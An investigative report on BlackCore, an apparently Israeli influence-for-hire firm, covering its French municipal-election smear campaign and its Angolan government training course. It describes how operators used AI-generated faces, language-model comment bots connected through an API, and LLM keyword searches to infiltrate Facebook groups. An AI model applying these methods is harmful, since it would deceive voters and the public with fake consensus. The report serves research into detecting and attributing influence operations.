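# BlackCore's influence operations for hire and the Citizen Lab investigation

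## What BlackCore is and how it was exposed

BlackCore is an Israeli outfit that sold covert influence operations on social media. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion by hiding who is speaking or how many people agree. The most detailed account of BlackCore's business is a *Research Note* by Alberto Fittarelli, John Scott-Railton and Maia Scott, published on 17 September 2026 by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Its main conclusion is that BlackCore ran a training course for government employees in Angola that included launching a real influence operation under supervision. French authorities had already linked BlackCore to a smear campaign against left-wing candidates in France's March 2026 municipal elections, and suspected it of activity around votes in New York and Scotland.

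### Influence for hire

Influence-for-hire is the business of running influence operations for paying clients. A client might want to ruin a rival's reputation or have a government's record praised. The operator sets up fake personas, which are social media accounts posing as people who do not exist. People in the trade and some investigators call them "avatars". The operator gives them names and faces and often puts them into online groups where the intended audience already talks.

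Fake personas can publish the client's message themselves, but much of their use is for artificial amplification, in which controlled accounts supply likes, comments, shares or followers to make content look popular. A reader who sees a hundred approving comments under a post may think a hundred people wrote them. Platforms also tend to show a post to more people once it draws reactions, so fake reactions can increase the number of real people who see it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network based in Israel whose automated accounts commented on the network's own main pages to extend the pages' reach.

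A client could in principle do all this itself, but it pays partly for convenience. As Antipov (2026) points out in *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис*, a buyer of a service like BlackCore's does not have to build a network of accounts, invent life stories for them, train people to run them or measure the results.

The other part is deniability. A politician whose own staff smear an opponent has to answer for it if the accounts are exposed, and a government that does the same in another country risks a diplomatic quarrel. If a contractor runs the accounts, investigators who trace them reach the contractor and may get no further. More intermediaries make the link between client and contractor harder to find. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, said that reporters posing as clients in 2022 had to go through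 a series of intermediaries, including former intelligence officers and communications consultants, to meet Team Jorge, an earlier Israeli seller of manipulation services. Meta also found a network in France and Spain whose freelancers were probably working for Russian individuals who wanted to hide its origin.

Attribution, the reasoning that links an operation to whoever ran it or paid for it, therefore has to identify both the operator and the client, and identifying the operator may not help identify the client. In the French campaign, investigators had a name for the probable operator by May 2026. In June, Guiton and Benjakob (2026) reported in *BlackCore : avant l’opération anti-LFI, une fausse ONG d’aide à la Palestine* that nobody had identified the client and that every lead, inside France or abroad, was still open.

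### Viginum and the Citizen Lab

Two bodies have published the most on BlackCore, and they investigated different questions. Viginum, a French state service created in 2021 and placed under the prime minister, detects foreign digital interference. It applies that term only when the content is plainly inaccurate or misleading; its spread is deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated; a foreign actor is involved; and the activity could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.

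That test does not require Viginum to name the client or the operator, as long as it can show foreign involvement. Viginum gave the name Rokh Solis to the set of accounts, websites and methods used against the French candidates, and found that it met all four criteria. Viginum judged that an Israeli company was probably behind the campaigns, but could not establish the company's identity or the limits of its role with enough confidence. It therefore confirmed foreign interference but did not prove that BlackCore was responsible.

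The Citizen Lab describes its work on disinformation as empirical research into the practices used, the people who conduct the campaigns, the effects on civil society, and the responses of platforms and governments. It is not responsible for protecting an election or applying a legal category. One of its earlier investigations, PRISONBREAK, covered an operation that used AI and aimed to overthrow the Iranian regime. The BlackCore study is part of a wider project on the influence-for-hire industry and examines how BlackCore builds fake profiles, amplifies content, markets itself and reports results to clients.

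### What is known about BlackCore itself

BlackCore offered influence, security and technology services to governments through its website, blackcore.online, whose domain dates from 22 August 2025. In the Reuters report *Exclusive-France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say*, Stargardter and Satter (2026) quoted BlackCore's description of itself as an "elite influence, cyber, and technology company" made for information warfare. It promised governments and political campaigns the means "to shape narratives".

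BlackCore also had a LinkedIn page with one post, from October 2025. Viginum attributed the post's 32 reactions to a network of inauthentic accounts, which would mean that BlackCore promoted its own advertisement with the kind of artificial popularity it sells.

Viginum could find no registration for BlackCore as a company in Israel. Stargardter and Satter also found none in Israeli corporate records, and could not establish who was behind BlackCore or verify where it was based. BlackCore claimed on its website to have more than fifteen years of experience, which Guiton and Benjakob contrasted with its lack of any legal existence or established reputation. The claim could still be true of the people involved, who may have worked under other names before 2025, but nobody can check it without knowing who they are.

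BlackCore may be a trading name for a registered business, an informal team, or a label that its owners meant to discard once it drew attention. Viginum calls it a pseudo-company and says it had technical or personal links with several Israeli technology firms, one of which, Galacticos, denies any connection. The Citizen Lab calls it an Israeli influence-for-hire company. The evidence that BlackCore is Israeli is stronger than the evidence that it is a company, and includes several kinds of trace, such as Hebrew text in the file data of its own logo. These traces suggest a location and a working language, but they don't identify an owner and aren't evidence that the Israeli state was involved.

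BlackCore has never publicly answered its investigators. Stargardter and Satter sent repeated messages through the website's contact form and LinkedIn but got no reply, and Antipov says the Citizen Lab also failed to reach BlackCore. The website and the LinkedIn page then disappeared. Viginum says they were removed after the press articles of May 2026, but the Reuters article of 13 May already describes both as offline, which suggests that someone began removing them once reporters started asking questions. Much of the material still available survives only as archived copies, including those of several subdomains (named parts of a web domain that can hold a separate site or tool). One of these, demo.blackcore.online, explained BlackCore's methods to prospective customers.

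### The order of disclosure

The first reports did not identify who was behind the operation. On 9 March 2026, six days before the first round of voting, the newspaper Le Monde revealed that attacks on candidates of La France Insoumise (LFI, or France Unbowed), a left-wing party, were part of a disinformation campaign. A day later, AFP's *France suspects foreign interference in key mayoral races* (2026) carried Viginum's first public statement on the affair and reported that a campaign from abroad had targeted the party's candidates for mayor in Marseille and Toulouse. A written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, lists the signs of inauthenticity that Viginum gave at that stage. They included AI-generated photographs, accounts with synchronised creation dates and automated fake accounts based in Asia, but nothing that pointed to Israel.

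Most of the fake personas at the centre of the operation vanished soon after Le Monde published its article, so Viginum could study only what remained. The satirical and investigative weekly Le Canard Enchaîné later reported that the authorities suspected an Israeli firm, without naming it.

Reuters named BlackCore on 13 May. Citing three sources, Stargardter and Satter reported that French authorities were examining whether BlackCore had carried out at least part of the campaign. They also had documents, independent of the French inquiry, in which BlackCore took credit for a social media operation on behalf of an African government. An individual had supplied the documents on condition that Reuters withhold certain details. When the reporters asked Meta about the African operation, it said the network behind it was tied to the French campaign. Meta said the activity originated in Israel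 and "primarily targeted France", but did not say who ran the network.

Later in May, the French daily Libération and the Israeli daily Haaretz jointly published the first public account of the technical infrastructure. Starting from BlackCore's web address, their reporters found a server in the United Kingdom that had also hosted login pages for what looked like influence tools. On 11 June, Guiton and Benjakob reported that the same trail led to a fictitious charity for Gaza that fake accounts had promoted in 2025.

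Viginum published two reports that same day. At a press conference with Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu, Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said that technical work had led the service to BlackCore. The reports mainly added new places where the firm was suspected of operating. L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* lists suspected interference in elections in New York City and Scotland, and suspected operations in Angola and Togo.

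These disclosures are not fully independent of one another. Reuters named BlackCore based on sources who described what French authorities were investigating. Libération's reporters said their own information confirmed Reuters' account, but that information also concerned what French state services had concluded. Viginum then wrote in June that the articles in Reuters, Libération and Haaretz had confirmed its conclusion. Much of the evidence about who attacked the LFI candidates therefore comes from one investigation. Meta's link between the African and French operations is stronger corroboration because Meta can examine the accounts itself. The two newspapers' work on the servers also provides stronger corroboration.

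Meta published a fuller account on 27 August. The company had removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Facebook pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts originating in Israel, and judged them to be the work of a hired operator that probably served several separate clients. Meta's entry did not name BlackCore, so the connection was easy to miss, and Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), published the same day, led with a different case. But the targets included the French municipal elections, Angola, Togo and the New York mayoral race, all of which Viginum had linked to BlackCore in June. Antipov reports that the Citizen Lab's researchers think Meta was probably describing BlackCore, though Meta has not said so.

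On 17 September, the Citizen Lab added a view of the work from the operator's side, through the Angolan course. Its researchers compared an internal report on the programme with accounts, pages and other material that had existed online. According to Antipov, they acknowledged that they could not independently identify BlackCore's staff or the Angolan participants, and had no direct confirmation that the training took place. They rated the programme as highly likely because the report matched the online material. The dates offer some further support. The course began on 19 January 2026 and ran for more than 14 weeks. The documents that Reuters saw in May concerned a 14-week operation, also begun in January, for an unnamed African government, so the two are very probably the same job.

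## What BlackCore sold and how its tools worked

A government seeking an influence operation would have found BlackCore through its web pages. Four subdomains of blackcore.online had names that fit the stages of a sale: demo, proposals, angola-plan and full-report. Much of what is known about the service comes from the surviving parts of the site, which Viginum and the Citizen Lab studied. This material is advertising, and BlackCore had reason to exaggerate the size and effectiveness of its network, so its figures are only sales claims until someone outside the company verifies them.

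### The offer

According to Antipov, BlackCore offered hundreds of "avatars" for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on its public site. It said it would use them to fill the platforms with coordinated messages, draw in real users and suppress unwelcome narratives with purpose-made content. It also promised clients that they would dominate a discussion and that it would run operations against rival narratives. On the demo subdomain, Viginum noted two more methods, sending personal messages in bulk and getting personas into communities such as Facebook groups.

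The rest of the package depends on the personas, because each message needs an apparent author. Viginum listed the accounts active in France and Angola. Many had AI-generated profile photos and very common names, such as Claire Martin and Sophie Dupont for French audiences or Maria Sousa and Paulo Carvalho for Angolan ones. Several of the French personas had matching accounts on Instagram or X. The operators also renamed accounts when they needed them elsewhere. One "Carlos Fernandes" in the Angolan group had earlier been "Alex Dupuis". Viginum thinks they probably bought at least one Facebook page, which dated from 2022, and renamed it in March 2026. Older accounts are useful because new ones look suspicious, and the name and photo are easy to change.

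The operators published the content mainly through a different kind of account, which Meta describes as pages and Instagram accounts posing as local civic brands, news sources, religious organisations and political activists. Readers were supposed to notice and follow these accounts. The operators built them the same way in each country but changed the message.

The operators were interested in communities because a Facebook group already has an audience, which a new persona lacks. Of 39 fake accounts that Viginum traced in the French campaign, 23 joined the same right-wing group on a single day, 7 September 2025. That was five months before anyone registered the websites attacking individual candidates. Either the operators already planned to target France, or they were gathering audiences in case a client later wanted them.

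BlackCore offered to counter rival narratives, but what Viginum saw of this work was cruder than the offer suggests. Just after midnight on 6 March 2026, at least 21 fake accounts posted the same link to an attack site under a post on a candidate's official Facebook page, all within about two minutes. The accounts made no argument and only put the accusation where the candidate's own supporters would read it.

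The evidence for bulk personal messages is even thinner. In October 2025, several deputies and staff of the Rassemblement National, the French far-right party, received alarming WhatsApp messages signed with the name of a dissolved Islamist group. Viginum connects these messages to the same set of operations, but several recipients are too few to confirm the mass messaging that BlackCore advertised.

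At the end of a campaign, the client got a report. The Citizen Lab lists reporting to clients among the practices it examined, and in the Angolan course Antipov mentions a spreadsheet that tied each post to its link, its groups and its persona. An operator can fake the reactions, comments and followers that it counts in such a report. Unless it separates its own accounts from everyone else's, the client cannot tell whether the campaign reached any real people. One fake page in the French campaign had 1,900 followers, all showing signs of being fake, and its posts drew no reactions. A report could have stated that follower count accurately and still misled the client about the page's audience. Viginum found that the French campaign as a whole got very little visibility, despite many attempts to amplify it.

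### Hundreds, 1,600 or several thousand

BlackCore's claims about the size of its network are inconsistent. Viginum found a figure of 1,600 avatars on the demo subdomain, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok combined. Antipov, summarising the Citizen Lab's note, mentions "hundreds" of avatars in one place and control of several thousand fake accounts in another.

The figures may refer to different things. "Hundreds" could be the number of avatars on each platform and 1,600 the total across platforms. Several thousand could be a count of accounts instead of personas, since one invented person may have profiles on three or four platforms. It could also include simple helper accounts that only like and comment and lack an avatar's detailed life story. Or BlackCore may have written its pages at different times without making them consistent, which would not be unusual in sales copy. The pages,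 as Viginum and Antipov describe them, don't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

Meta counted 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts in its August report on the Israeli network, the closest figure available to an outside count. If the network was BlackCore's, as the Citizen Lab thinks probable, the claim of 1,600 is at least the right order of magnitude. Meta's figure neither confirms nor rules out several thousand, because it leaves out TikTok and X, where the network was also active, and combines showpiece accounts with helpers.

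### The "Mother-Child" method

Meta did not name the operator, so the description below applies to BlackCore only if the Citizen Lab is right that BlackCore was the operator. It probably is, because the country, targets and methods match.

The operators called their amplification method "Mother-Child". The mother is presumably a main account, such as a page posing as a local news source. The children are clusters of automated fake accounts. When the main account posts something, the fake accounts add AI-written comments tailored to the post, so anyone who comes across it sees what appears to be a conversation already under way.

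The comments suited the post, which would have made them harder to recognize as automated. In the same report, Meta describes a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria whose accounts published identical text in quick succession, which suggests they used a script. A language model avoids this repetition because it can write a hundred different comments on one post as easily as one. In a separate passage on AI, Meta says that a commercial operation based in Israel automated its commenting by connecting its system to an AI platform's API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. This is almost certainly the same operation that posted the comments suited to the post, since Meta describes both in nearly the same words. Meta did not say which AI platform the operators used.

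Meta considered the helper accounts fairly unsophisticated, but few people inspect the profile behind a comment, so they didn't need to be better. When a page attacking one of the French candidates published its first post, 500 Facebook pages liked it that day. Many of those pages had no followers and described themselves as beauty pages. On X, Viginum found a group of automated accounts that mostly commented on lifestyle and cryptocurrency posts, in five languages, and only occasionally turned to politics. These helpers look like a general stock that an operator can use for any job, while it builds the main accounts for a particular client.

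Meta removed 1,263 accounts, pages and groups belonging to the network, against 144 for the next largest influence network in the same report. Most of the difference probably comes from the network's stock of helpers, which are cheap, so it is weak evidence of influence. About 32,500 accounts followed one or more of the network's four Facebook pages, and about 248,000 followed one or more of its Instagram accounts. Meta did not estimate how many of those followers were real people, and firms in this trade fake follower counts.

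The Israeli operators spent only about $100 on advertisements, while a network from France and Spain in the same report spent around $21,400. The Israeli operators were evidently trying to reach people without paying Meta, by making posts look popular.

Fake popularity by itself costs very little. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga that studies manipulation of social media, tested the market by buying it for advertisements on five platforms. For €252 it got 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 fake comments. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok left most of the fake engagement it bought in place. A government that only wanted comments could get them this cheaply, so BlackCore had to be selling something more, probably the rest of the package (personas, local brands, content and somebody to run it all).

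The network targeted France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States. Meta found partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. A small cluster of automated accounts targeted the New York mayoral race. It seems unlikely that one client would want all of this, which is consistent with Meta's judgement that the operators worked for several.

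Meta describes the messaging in Angola as anti-government, but the Angolan accounts that Viginum found promoted the government and its ruling party, and the Citizen Lab describes a course for government employees. BlackCore might have had two Angolan clients, or it might have run fake accounts on both sides. Meta's one-line summary might also be wrong. Meta gave no examples from Angola that would help show which explanation is right.

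### The software

Viginum also found traces of the tools. Two web domains had shared a server with one of BlackCore's subdomains, and they led Viginum to many other subdomains that seemed to be used only to access amplification software. Viginum describes two of the programs in some detail.

One tool helped its user find Facebook groups. The user entered a topic, a language model suggested the most relevant keywords, and the program appears to have searched for the main groups on the subject using those keywords. An operator would therefore need much less local knowledge. Someone working in Tel Aviv may not know what people in Toulouse or Luanda call their political groups, but a language model can make a decent guess.

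Viginum has not shown that the operators used this program to choose which groups their personas joined, but the pattern suggests they may have. On 23 February 2026, accounts from the French campaign joined a group for Arabs in Toulouse and another for Muslims in Marseille, two of the cities where candidates were under attack. Other groups look like unchecked search results. On 1 January 2026, some of the accounts joined groups for evangelical Christians in Burkina Faso, for prayer in Haitian Creole, and for people learning the keyboard. The keyboard group may have turned up in a search for churches because its members included church musicians. The operators could also have joined harmless groups on purpose, to make the accounts look ordinary.

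The other program was called "Avatar Data Generator". Viginum says it was probably an application for managing personas, but this is uncertain because the published evidence consists largely of web addresses and the title of a login page. That title credits the program to Galacticos AI, which denies any connection with BlackCore. Judging by its name, the program produced the details a fake profile needs, such as a name, a home town and a biography. Whether it could also operate the accounts is unknown.

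A Facebook page called "AAA Number 2" seems to have existed only for testing. In September and October 2024 someone filled it with posts that gave the name of an action and a date, such as "react 1 30-10". The posts then stopped for a year and resumed in October 2025. On 13 October that year, 39 fake accounts with Vietnamese profiles posted links to one of the French operation's websites, and eight of them also reposted the same item on their own profiles. Viginum thinks the operators may have been testing automated interactions on the page. If so, somebody was working on this software nearly a year before blackcore.online existed. That would modestly support BlackCore's claim to have a past, though BlackCore could also have bought the tool from whoever built it.

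### What AI did and what people still did

BlackCore used AI for at least four tasks: creating faces for personas, making illustrations, writing comments and suggesting search terms. Viginum states outright that the faces were AI-generated, while the Citizen Lab, in Antipov's account, considers this probable. File names on one of the French websites show that its logo was made with Gemini, Google's AI model.

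Nobody seems to have checked all of the comments before they went out. Several fake accounts commented in French under official posts by the Angolan government, whose language is Portuguese. Viginum suspects a translation error.

By 2026 none of this set BlackCore apart. Meta found that every influence network in its August report used generative AI. Some used it more carefully. A Russian network gave its invented analysts matching AI photographs and videos, along with biographies and research articles, while the Israeli network used AI mainly to produce content in volume.

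People still decided whom to attack and what to accuse them of, and they invented the organisations that would make the accusations. Several images on the French websites were made in Canva, an online design program, and carry the same author's name in their file data, so a person (or at least one person's account) had been laying out graphics. One operator seems to have uploaded a screenshot of their own desktop to an attack site by mistake. Some of the AI video came through human contractors. A customer whom Viginum linked to the fake charity for Gaza used Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, to order AI-generated videos apparently meant for audiences in Togo or Gabon. Someone also pasted leaflets on walls in Marseille.

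The software that Viginum and Meta describe asked a language model for a comment and posted the answer, which automated one step of the job. Neither reports that it chose its own targets or changed its plan when something failed. Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen hostile actors make extensive use of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The New York Times reported in September that groups in several countries were already using agents to run influence campaigns. *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* (Adelson, 2026) describes one case, in which a company in Tel Aviv used AI agents to control about a thousand accounts that joined discussions of elections. The case resembles the network Meta described in country and rough size, but that is not enough to identify the company as BlackCore.

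The AI did not hide the operation either. Meta says it identified the networks in its report through their behaviour, technical traces and the connections between accounts, which are hard to disguise however natural the writing is. Even when the comments vary, posting them all at once reveals that the accounts are coordinated. Under a video on one of the French pages, nine of the 18 comments still visible to Viginum had gone up at exactly 12:40 on 21 February 2026.

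## The training course for government employees in Angola

BlackCore mostly advertised work that its own people would carry out, but in Angola it very probably gave lessons too. The course that the Citizen Lab described taught the client's own staff to do what a client normally pays a contractor to do.

A training course is an odd purchase for a government whose main worry is deniability, because its own employees run the operations and every trainee is a possible witness. But the government can continue after the contract ends, paying only a few salaries, and its staff know the country. Press office staff in Luanda would not have posted the comments in French, because Angola's official language is Portuguese.

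### What the course taught

Antipov's summary of the Citizen Lab's note describes a course in digital communications for employees of state bodies. It covered storytelling, copywriting (writing text that gets a reader to do something), traffic management (usually bringing visitors to a page, often with advertising) and work on social media. An ordinary marketing course could teach the same subjects, and a health ministry could use them all openly to get people vaccinated.

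In the practical part of the course, trainees launched real campaigns and then reviewed the results with their teachers. Practising on live material is normal in marketing courses, but this material included an invented news outlet and invented people, and the Angolans who read the posts did not know they were part of an exercise.

Zazoom's *Ecco come un’azienda israeliana di marketing insegna ai governi a disinformare* (2026), which relays an article from the Italian outlet InsideOver, gives the course's length as three months or more. That agrees with Antipov's account of more than 14 weeks, since 14 weeks from 19 January run to 27 April. Zazoom lists the aims as building favourable stories about the government's work, creating fake profiles and artificially increasing the spread of content. It describes the result as a disinformation team inside the Angolan government, but the evidence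 doesn't show that the trainees formed one, because neither Zazoom nor Antipov reports what they did after the course.

Viginum had already found the course through the subdomain angola-plan.blackcore.online. An archived copy refers to training given to the Angolan government in February 2026. That month is within the period Antipov gives, so both dates probably refer to the same course. The page may have described one stage of the programme or an earlier version of the timetable.

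If the dates are right and BlackCore also ran the French campaign, it was running the course and the campaign at the same time. The four main websites attacking the French candidates were registered between 9 and 19 February, in the fourth and fifth weeks of the course. Le Monde exposed the campaign at the start of the eighth week. The course apparently continued for another seven weeks and would have finished about two weeks before Reuters named BlackCore.

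The number of trainees, their ranks and the offices they worked for are unknown. "Government employees" could mean junior press officers or people from an intelligence service. It is also unknown who paid for the course. Viginum took the angola-plan page as a sign that BlackCore had dealt directly with the Angolan government. That is the natural reading, but a local consultant could have resold the course, or the ruling party could have paid for it.

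### Agita News and the "FB Activity" spreadsheet

Much of the practical work centered on Agita News, an invented news page (*agita* is Portuguese for, roughly, "stirs up"). Such a page is useful because praise for a government is somewhat more convincing when it seems to come from an independent news outlet than when it comes from the government itself.

According to Antipov, the operators spread Agita News's content through invented people and Facebook groups. This would mean that a persona shared a link to an Agita News post in a group, where members saw it as a recommendation from somebody who looked like one of them. A suspicious reader would have had to check both the person who shared the link and the outlet that published it.

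Antipov calls some of the posts deceptive but does not describe their content. Going by the aims that Zazoom reports, they should have favoured the government, but Meta called the messaging in Angola anti-government. The disguise might explain the difference, because a news page that never criticises the government soon looks like a government page. A few complaints about, say, potholes or power cuts would make the praise more believable. This is a guess, and confirming it would require seeing the posts.

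The operators tracked their work in a spreadsheet called "FB Activity", which recorded each post's date, page, link, groups and persona. Social media teams keep similar records, usually called content calendars, and only the persona column is unusual. People who run several invented characters need it because they might otherwise post the same link to a group twice as the same character, or make the same recommendation in one group as two characters on the same morning. In a course, the spreadsheet would also have let the teachers see who had completed their assignments.

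Such a document is very useful to investigators because BlackCore wrote down the connections between personas and pages. Viginum had to use timing, shared posts and common groups to infer which personas in France worked for which pages. A researcher who can confirm one entry in the document can then examine the page, persona and groups it lists.

The columns Antipov lists all concern what the operators did. A sheet like this can show that a persona shared 40 links in a month as planned, but not whether anyone in the groups believed them.

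### How the Citizen Lab reached "highly likely"

The Citizen Lab's researchers compared the internal report on the programme with what had existed online, and could confirm with high confidence that two of the five persona names in the spreadsheet were fake.

Two of the five names were confirmed, and the other three might have escaped confirmation for several reasons. The personas that Viginum found in Angola had extremely common names, including five Silvas, five Costas and two accounts called Carlos Fernandes. If the names in the spreadsheet were as common, a researcher with only a name would find hundreds of candidates, most of them real people. Platforms may also have removed some of the accounts, or operators may have deleted them. One of the names may even have belonged to a real person, perhaps a trainee who used their own profile, and a researcher would be right to want strong evidence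 before calling that person a fake.

The matching is good evidence that the operation took place, because anyone forging the report would have needed to know about an obscure news page and the invented people around it, or to have created them. It is weaker evidence that there was a course. Outside observers can't tell whether a trainee in Luanda or a BlackCore employee in Tel Aviv is using an account, so BlackCore could in principle have run everything itself and described it as training.

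Whether that is plausible depends on who was meant to read the report. If BlackCore wrote it for the Angolan client, it could have exaggerated the results but could hardly have invented the course, because the client would know that nobody had attended one. If BlackCore wrote it to impress other governments, it could have made up almost anything they couldn't check. Antipov calls the document an internal report, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that BlackCore invented the course purely to win sales.

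The angola-plan page, which Viginum found on BlackCore's website, lends the report a little support. Viginum published its finding three months before the Citizen Lab did, so two investigations with different material both found references to training for the Angolan government. This makes forgery by a third party less plausible. But the page and the report both come from BlackCore, so they corroborate each other less than statements from the company and a trainee would.

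Since the Citizen Lab had no direct confirmation of the training, its rating of "highly likely" seems fair. It is somewhat more certain that the operation existed than that the training took place, and somewhat less certain who attended. A contract, an invoice or one participant willing to talk would resolve most of the uncertainty.

### What the reach figures can show

One of the operation's Agita News posts got close to 200,000 views. Some of the deceptive posts drew about 20,000 reactions, and a few later approached 50,000. According to Truth Africa's *Who is Maria Alberto, and her ghost army of digital sockpuppets?*, an investigation of earlier fake accounts in Angola, about 5.8 million people in the country, roughly 15% of the population, used Facebook in December 2024. If each view came from a different Facebook user in Angola, the Agita News post reached more than 3% of them.

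It almost certainly reached fewer people than the number of views. Facebook counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person who scrolls past a post three times can add three views. Some of the viewers may not have been in Angola, since the pro-government accounts that Viginum found had joined groups for Angolans abroad, including one for the ruling party's members in Lisbon. Views can also be bought, and in NATO StratCom COE's test, €252 paid for about that many.

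An account can leave only one reaction on a Facebook post. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, and BlackCore claimed to have several thousand fake accounts, but both numbers are far below 20,000. Most of the reactions must therefore have come from real users or from commercial sellers of likes, who have far larger stocks of accounts.

There is a reason to suspect that the reactions came from the sellers. If the posts with nearly 50,000 reactions had no more views than the post that approached 200,000, about one view in four led to a reaction. Real people scroll past most posts, so that rate would be extraordinary for a news page that was unknown in December. However, Antipov does not give views and reactions for the same post, and the posts with the most reactions may have had many more views. The rise from 20,000 reactions towards 50,000 could also mean either that real people were still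 sharing the posts or that somebody had bought more reactions.

Even if every view and reaction was real, they would not show that the posts had persuaded anybody. Facebook counts a view when a post appears on a screen, and a reaction when somebody taps any of its symbols, including the laughing and angry faces. Many of the groups that the pro-government accounts had joined were supporters' groups, where a post praising the government would collect likes from people who already agreed with it. To show persuasion, BlackCore would have had to compare the opinions of people who saw the posts with those of similar people who didn't, for example with a survey before and after. Antipov mentions no such comparison.

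BlackCore also had an incentive to favor high reaction counts, because it taught the course, helped run the campaign and then reviewed the results itself for a paying client. The trainees had a similar incentive, since their superiors would presumably ask what the course had achieved. Neither had anything to gain by asking how many of the 50,000 reactions to a post came from real Angolans.

The figures are still useful because they set an upper limit on a post's direct audience and show that the posts stayed online long enough to collect that many reactions. If the Citizen Lab's researchers saw the counts on Facebook themselves, then the reactions came from readers or sellers of likes, and BlackCore did not just make up the numbers for a report.

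### The 48 accounts that Viginum found

While tracing the fake personas in the French municipal campaign, Viginum found 48 similar accounts that addressed Angolans, all of them still active when it completed its report in June 2026. The accounts reposted the same material, and liked and commented on the same posts. They promoted content that came from the Angolan government or favoured the ruling party, the MPLA (People's Movement for the Liberation of Angola), whose leader, João Lourenço, is also the country's president.

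Two accounts that had liked posts by four of the Angolan personas linked the operation to France. The accounts, "Romi Shushan" and "Shirel Matana", gave locations in Israel and had earlier been French personas named "Maxime Meireles" and "Amélie Charpentier". Accounts posing as Ukrainians had also reacted to the same posts, which suggests that whoever ran the Angolan personas had a Ukrainian set as well. Viginum concluded that a single operator could be behind the French and Angolan operations.

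Viginum then hypothesized that the 48 accounts were part of BlackCore's work for the Angolan government, based on the angola-plan page and technical connections between the websites involved. Part of this reasoning depends on the link between the French accounts and BlackCore, and is no more certain than that link. IRIS (2026), a French institute of international affairs, notes that Viginum drew the link only cautiously.

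Viginum's material on Angola lists the Facebook groups that the accounts joined, with dates. Apart from one entry dated 2024, which looks like a typing error, the earliest is 20 May 2025. That is eight months before the course began and three months before anyone registered blackcore.online, so the accounts cannot have originated with the course. Either BlackCore's people were already working in Angola under another name, or they took over accounts that somebody else had prepared.

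The choice of groups changed over time:

| When accounts joined | Examples of groups |
|---|---|
| May and June 2025 | "Politics for All", "Angola: Peoples and Languages", a group for public complaints |
| September 2025 | "The Most Beautiful Women of Angola" |
| November 2025 | "MPLA Cubango", the MPLA in Lisbon, "MPLA heading for 2027 and victory is certain", a group for lawyers and law students |
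| December 2025 | "Angola in Movement", an MPLA group in Viana |
| Late January and February 2026 | Further accounts joined several of the same groups |

The accounts joined general groups first and party groups mostly from November. One group that stands out supports Abel Chivukuvuku, an opposition politician, for president in 2027. At least one account joined it on 8 November 2025. An operator might want a persona there to present the government's case to its opponents, or just to read what they were saying.

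Between 24 and 26 January 2026, within about a week of the start of the course, accounts from the set joined six of the groups on the list. More followed in the first half of February. This would be expected if teachers or trainees were preparing personas for a live exercise. But similar bursts occurred in November, when no course is known to have been running, so the timing is only suggestive.

Viginum also found "Politizando Angola", a brand that resembles Agita News. It had an Instagram account, created in January 2026, and a Facebook page that had joined the same groups as the fake personas. Its logo appears in a video from a TikTok account whose listed location was Israel. Both brands may have been exercises for the course, or "Politizando Angola" may have belonged to a separate campaign that BlackCore ran itself. An overlap between the five names in the "FB Activity" spreadsheet and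 Viginum's 48 accounts would do much to settle this question, but Antipov does not name the five or mention an overlap.

### Fake supporters before BlackCore

Angola had fake online supporters before BlackCore. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Mind Farce* describes a network of accounts linked to an Israeli public relations firm that was posting about the country's politics by 2022. Truth Africa's investigation describes a domestic group of accounts that had praised Lourenço and the MPLA for at least three years, mostly in comments under the presidency's Facebook posts.

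One of the fake accounts, "Maria Alberto", posed as a young Angolan influencer. It had 408 followers and used a photograph of an American model. On 18 March 2025 the presidency announced that peace talks in Luanda between the Congolese government and the M23 rebels would not take place that day. Real users complained about the government's handling of the talks. Within minutes, "Maria Alberto" and at least three similar accounts were praising Angola as a mediator.

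Some readers mocked the comments. One told "Maria Alberto" that even she didn't believe what she was saying. Another attributed the comment to the "psychological action office", a popular name for a unit under the president's military staff. Truth Africa found that the accounts often copied one another's text and got little engagement. A simple count of comments would have included the mocking replies as engagement, which is another reason to be wary of the totals in a report to a client.

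Truth Africa concluded that the network originated in the presidency. The accounts regularly shared material from the presidency's press centre and were connected on Facebook to its technical staff and to activists from the party's youth wing. This suggests a link to the presidency, but young party members acting on their own might have shared similar material and had similar connections.

No evidence links these older accounts to BlackCore or shows that the people behind them attended the course. They do show what such a course could offer, and anyone who had watched them fail might well have thought it worth paying for. "Maria Alberto" had a stolen photograph that an image search could trace, whereas an AI-generated face has no original to find. She also pasted stock phrases under official posts, where critics were ready to respond. A page like Agita News doesn't look like a government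 mouthpiece, and personas in ordinary groups meet people who haven't come to argue with the president.

The older network also makes attribution harder. A fake account that praises the MPLA might belong to BlackCore, someone in the presidency, party volunteers or another contractor. Its political message isn't enough to identify who runs it, so the likes from "Romi Shushan" and "Shirel Matana" are important to Viginum's case.

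### The 2027 elections and the Russian trial

Angola is due to hold elections in 2027, and judging by the groups that the fake accounts joined, party supporters were already looking ahead to them in 2025. A government that wanted its own people to be able to run online campaigns would sensibly train them about a year ahead, which fits the timing of the course. However, neither Antipov nor Zazoom says that the election was the course's purpose.

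While the course was under way, Angola was preparing to try two Russians for covert influence work. The authorities had arrested Igor Ratchin, a political consultant, and Lev Lakshtanov, a translator, in August 2025. Desert Radio's *Inside the alleged Russian operation to trigger anti-government protests in Angola* (2026), a repost of a BBC article, describes an indictment with 11 charges, including terrorism, espionage and influence peddling. Prosecutors accused the men of stirring up protests, running a disinformation campaign and trying to interfere in the presidential election. The article appeared on 24 March 2026, in the tenth week of BlackCore's course.

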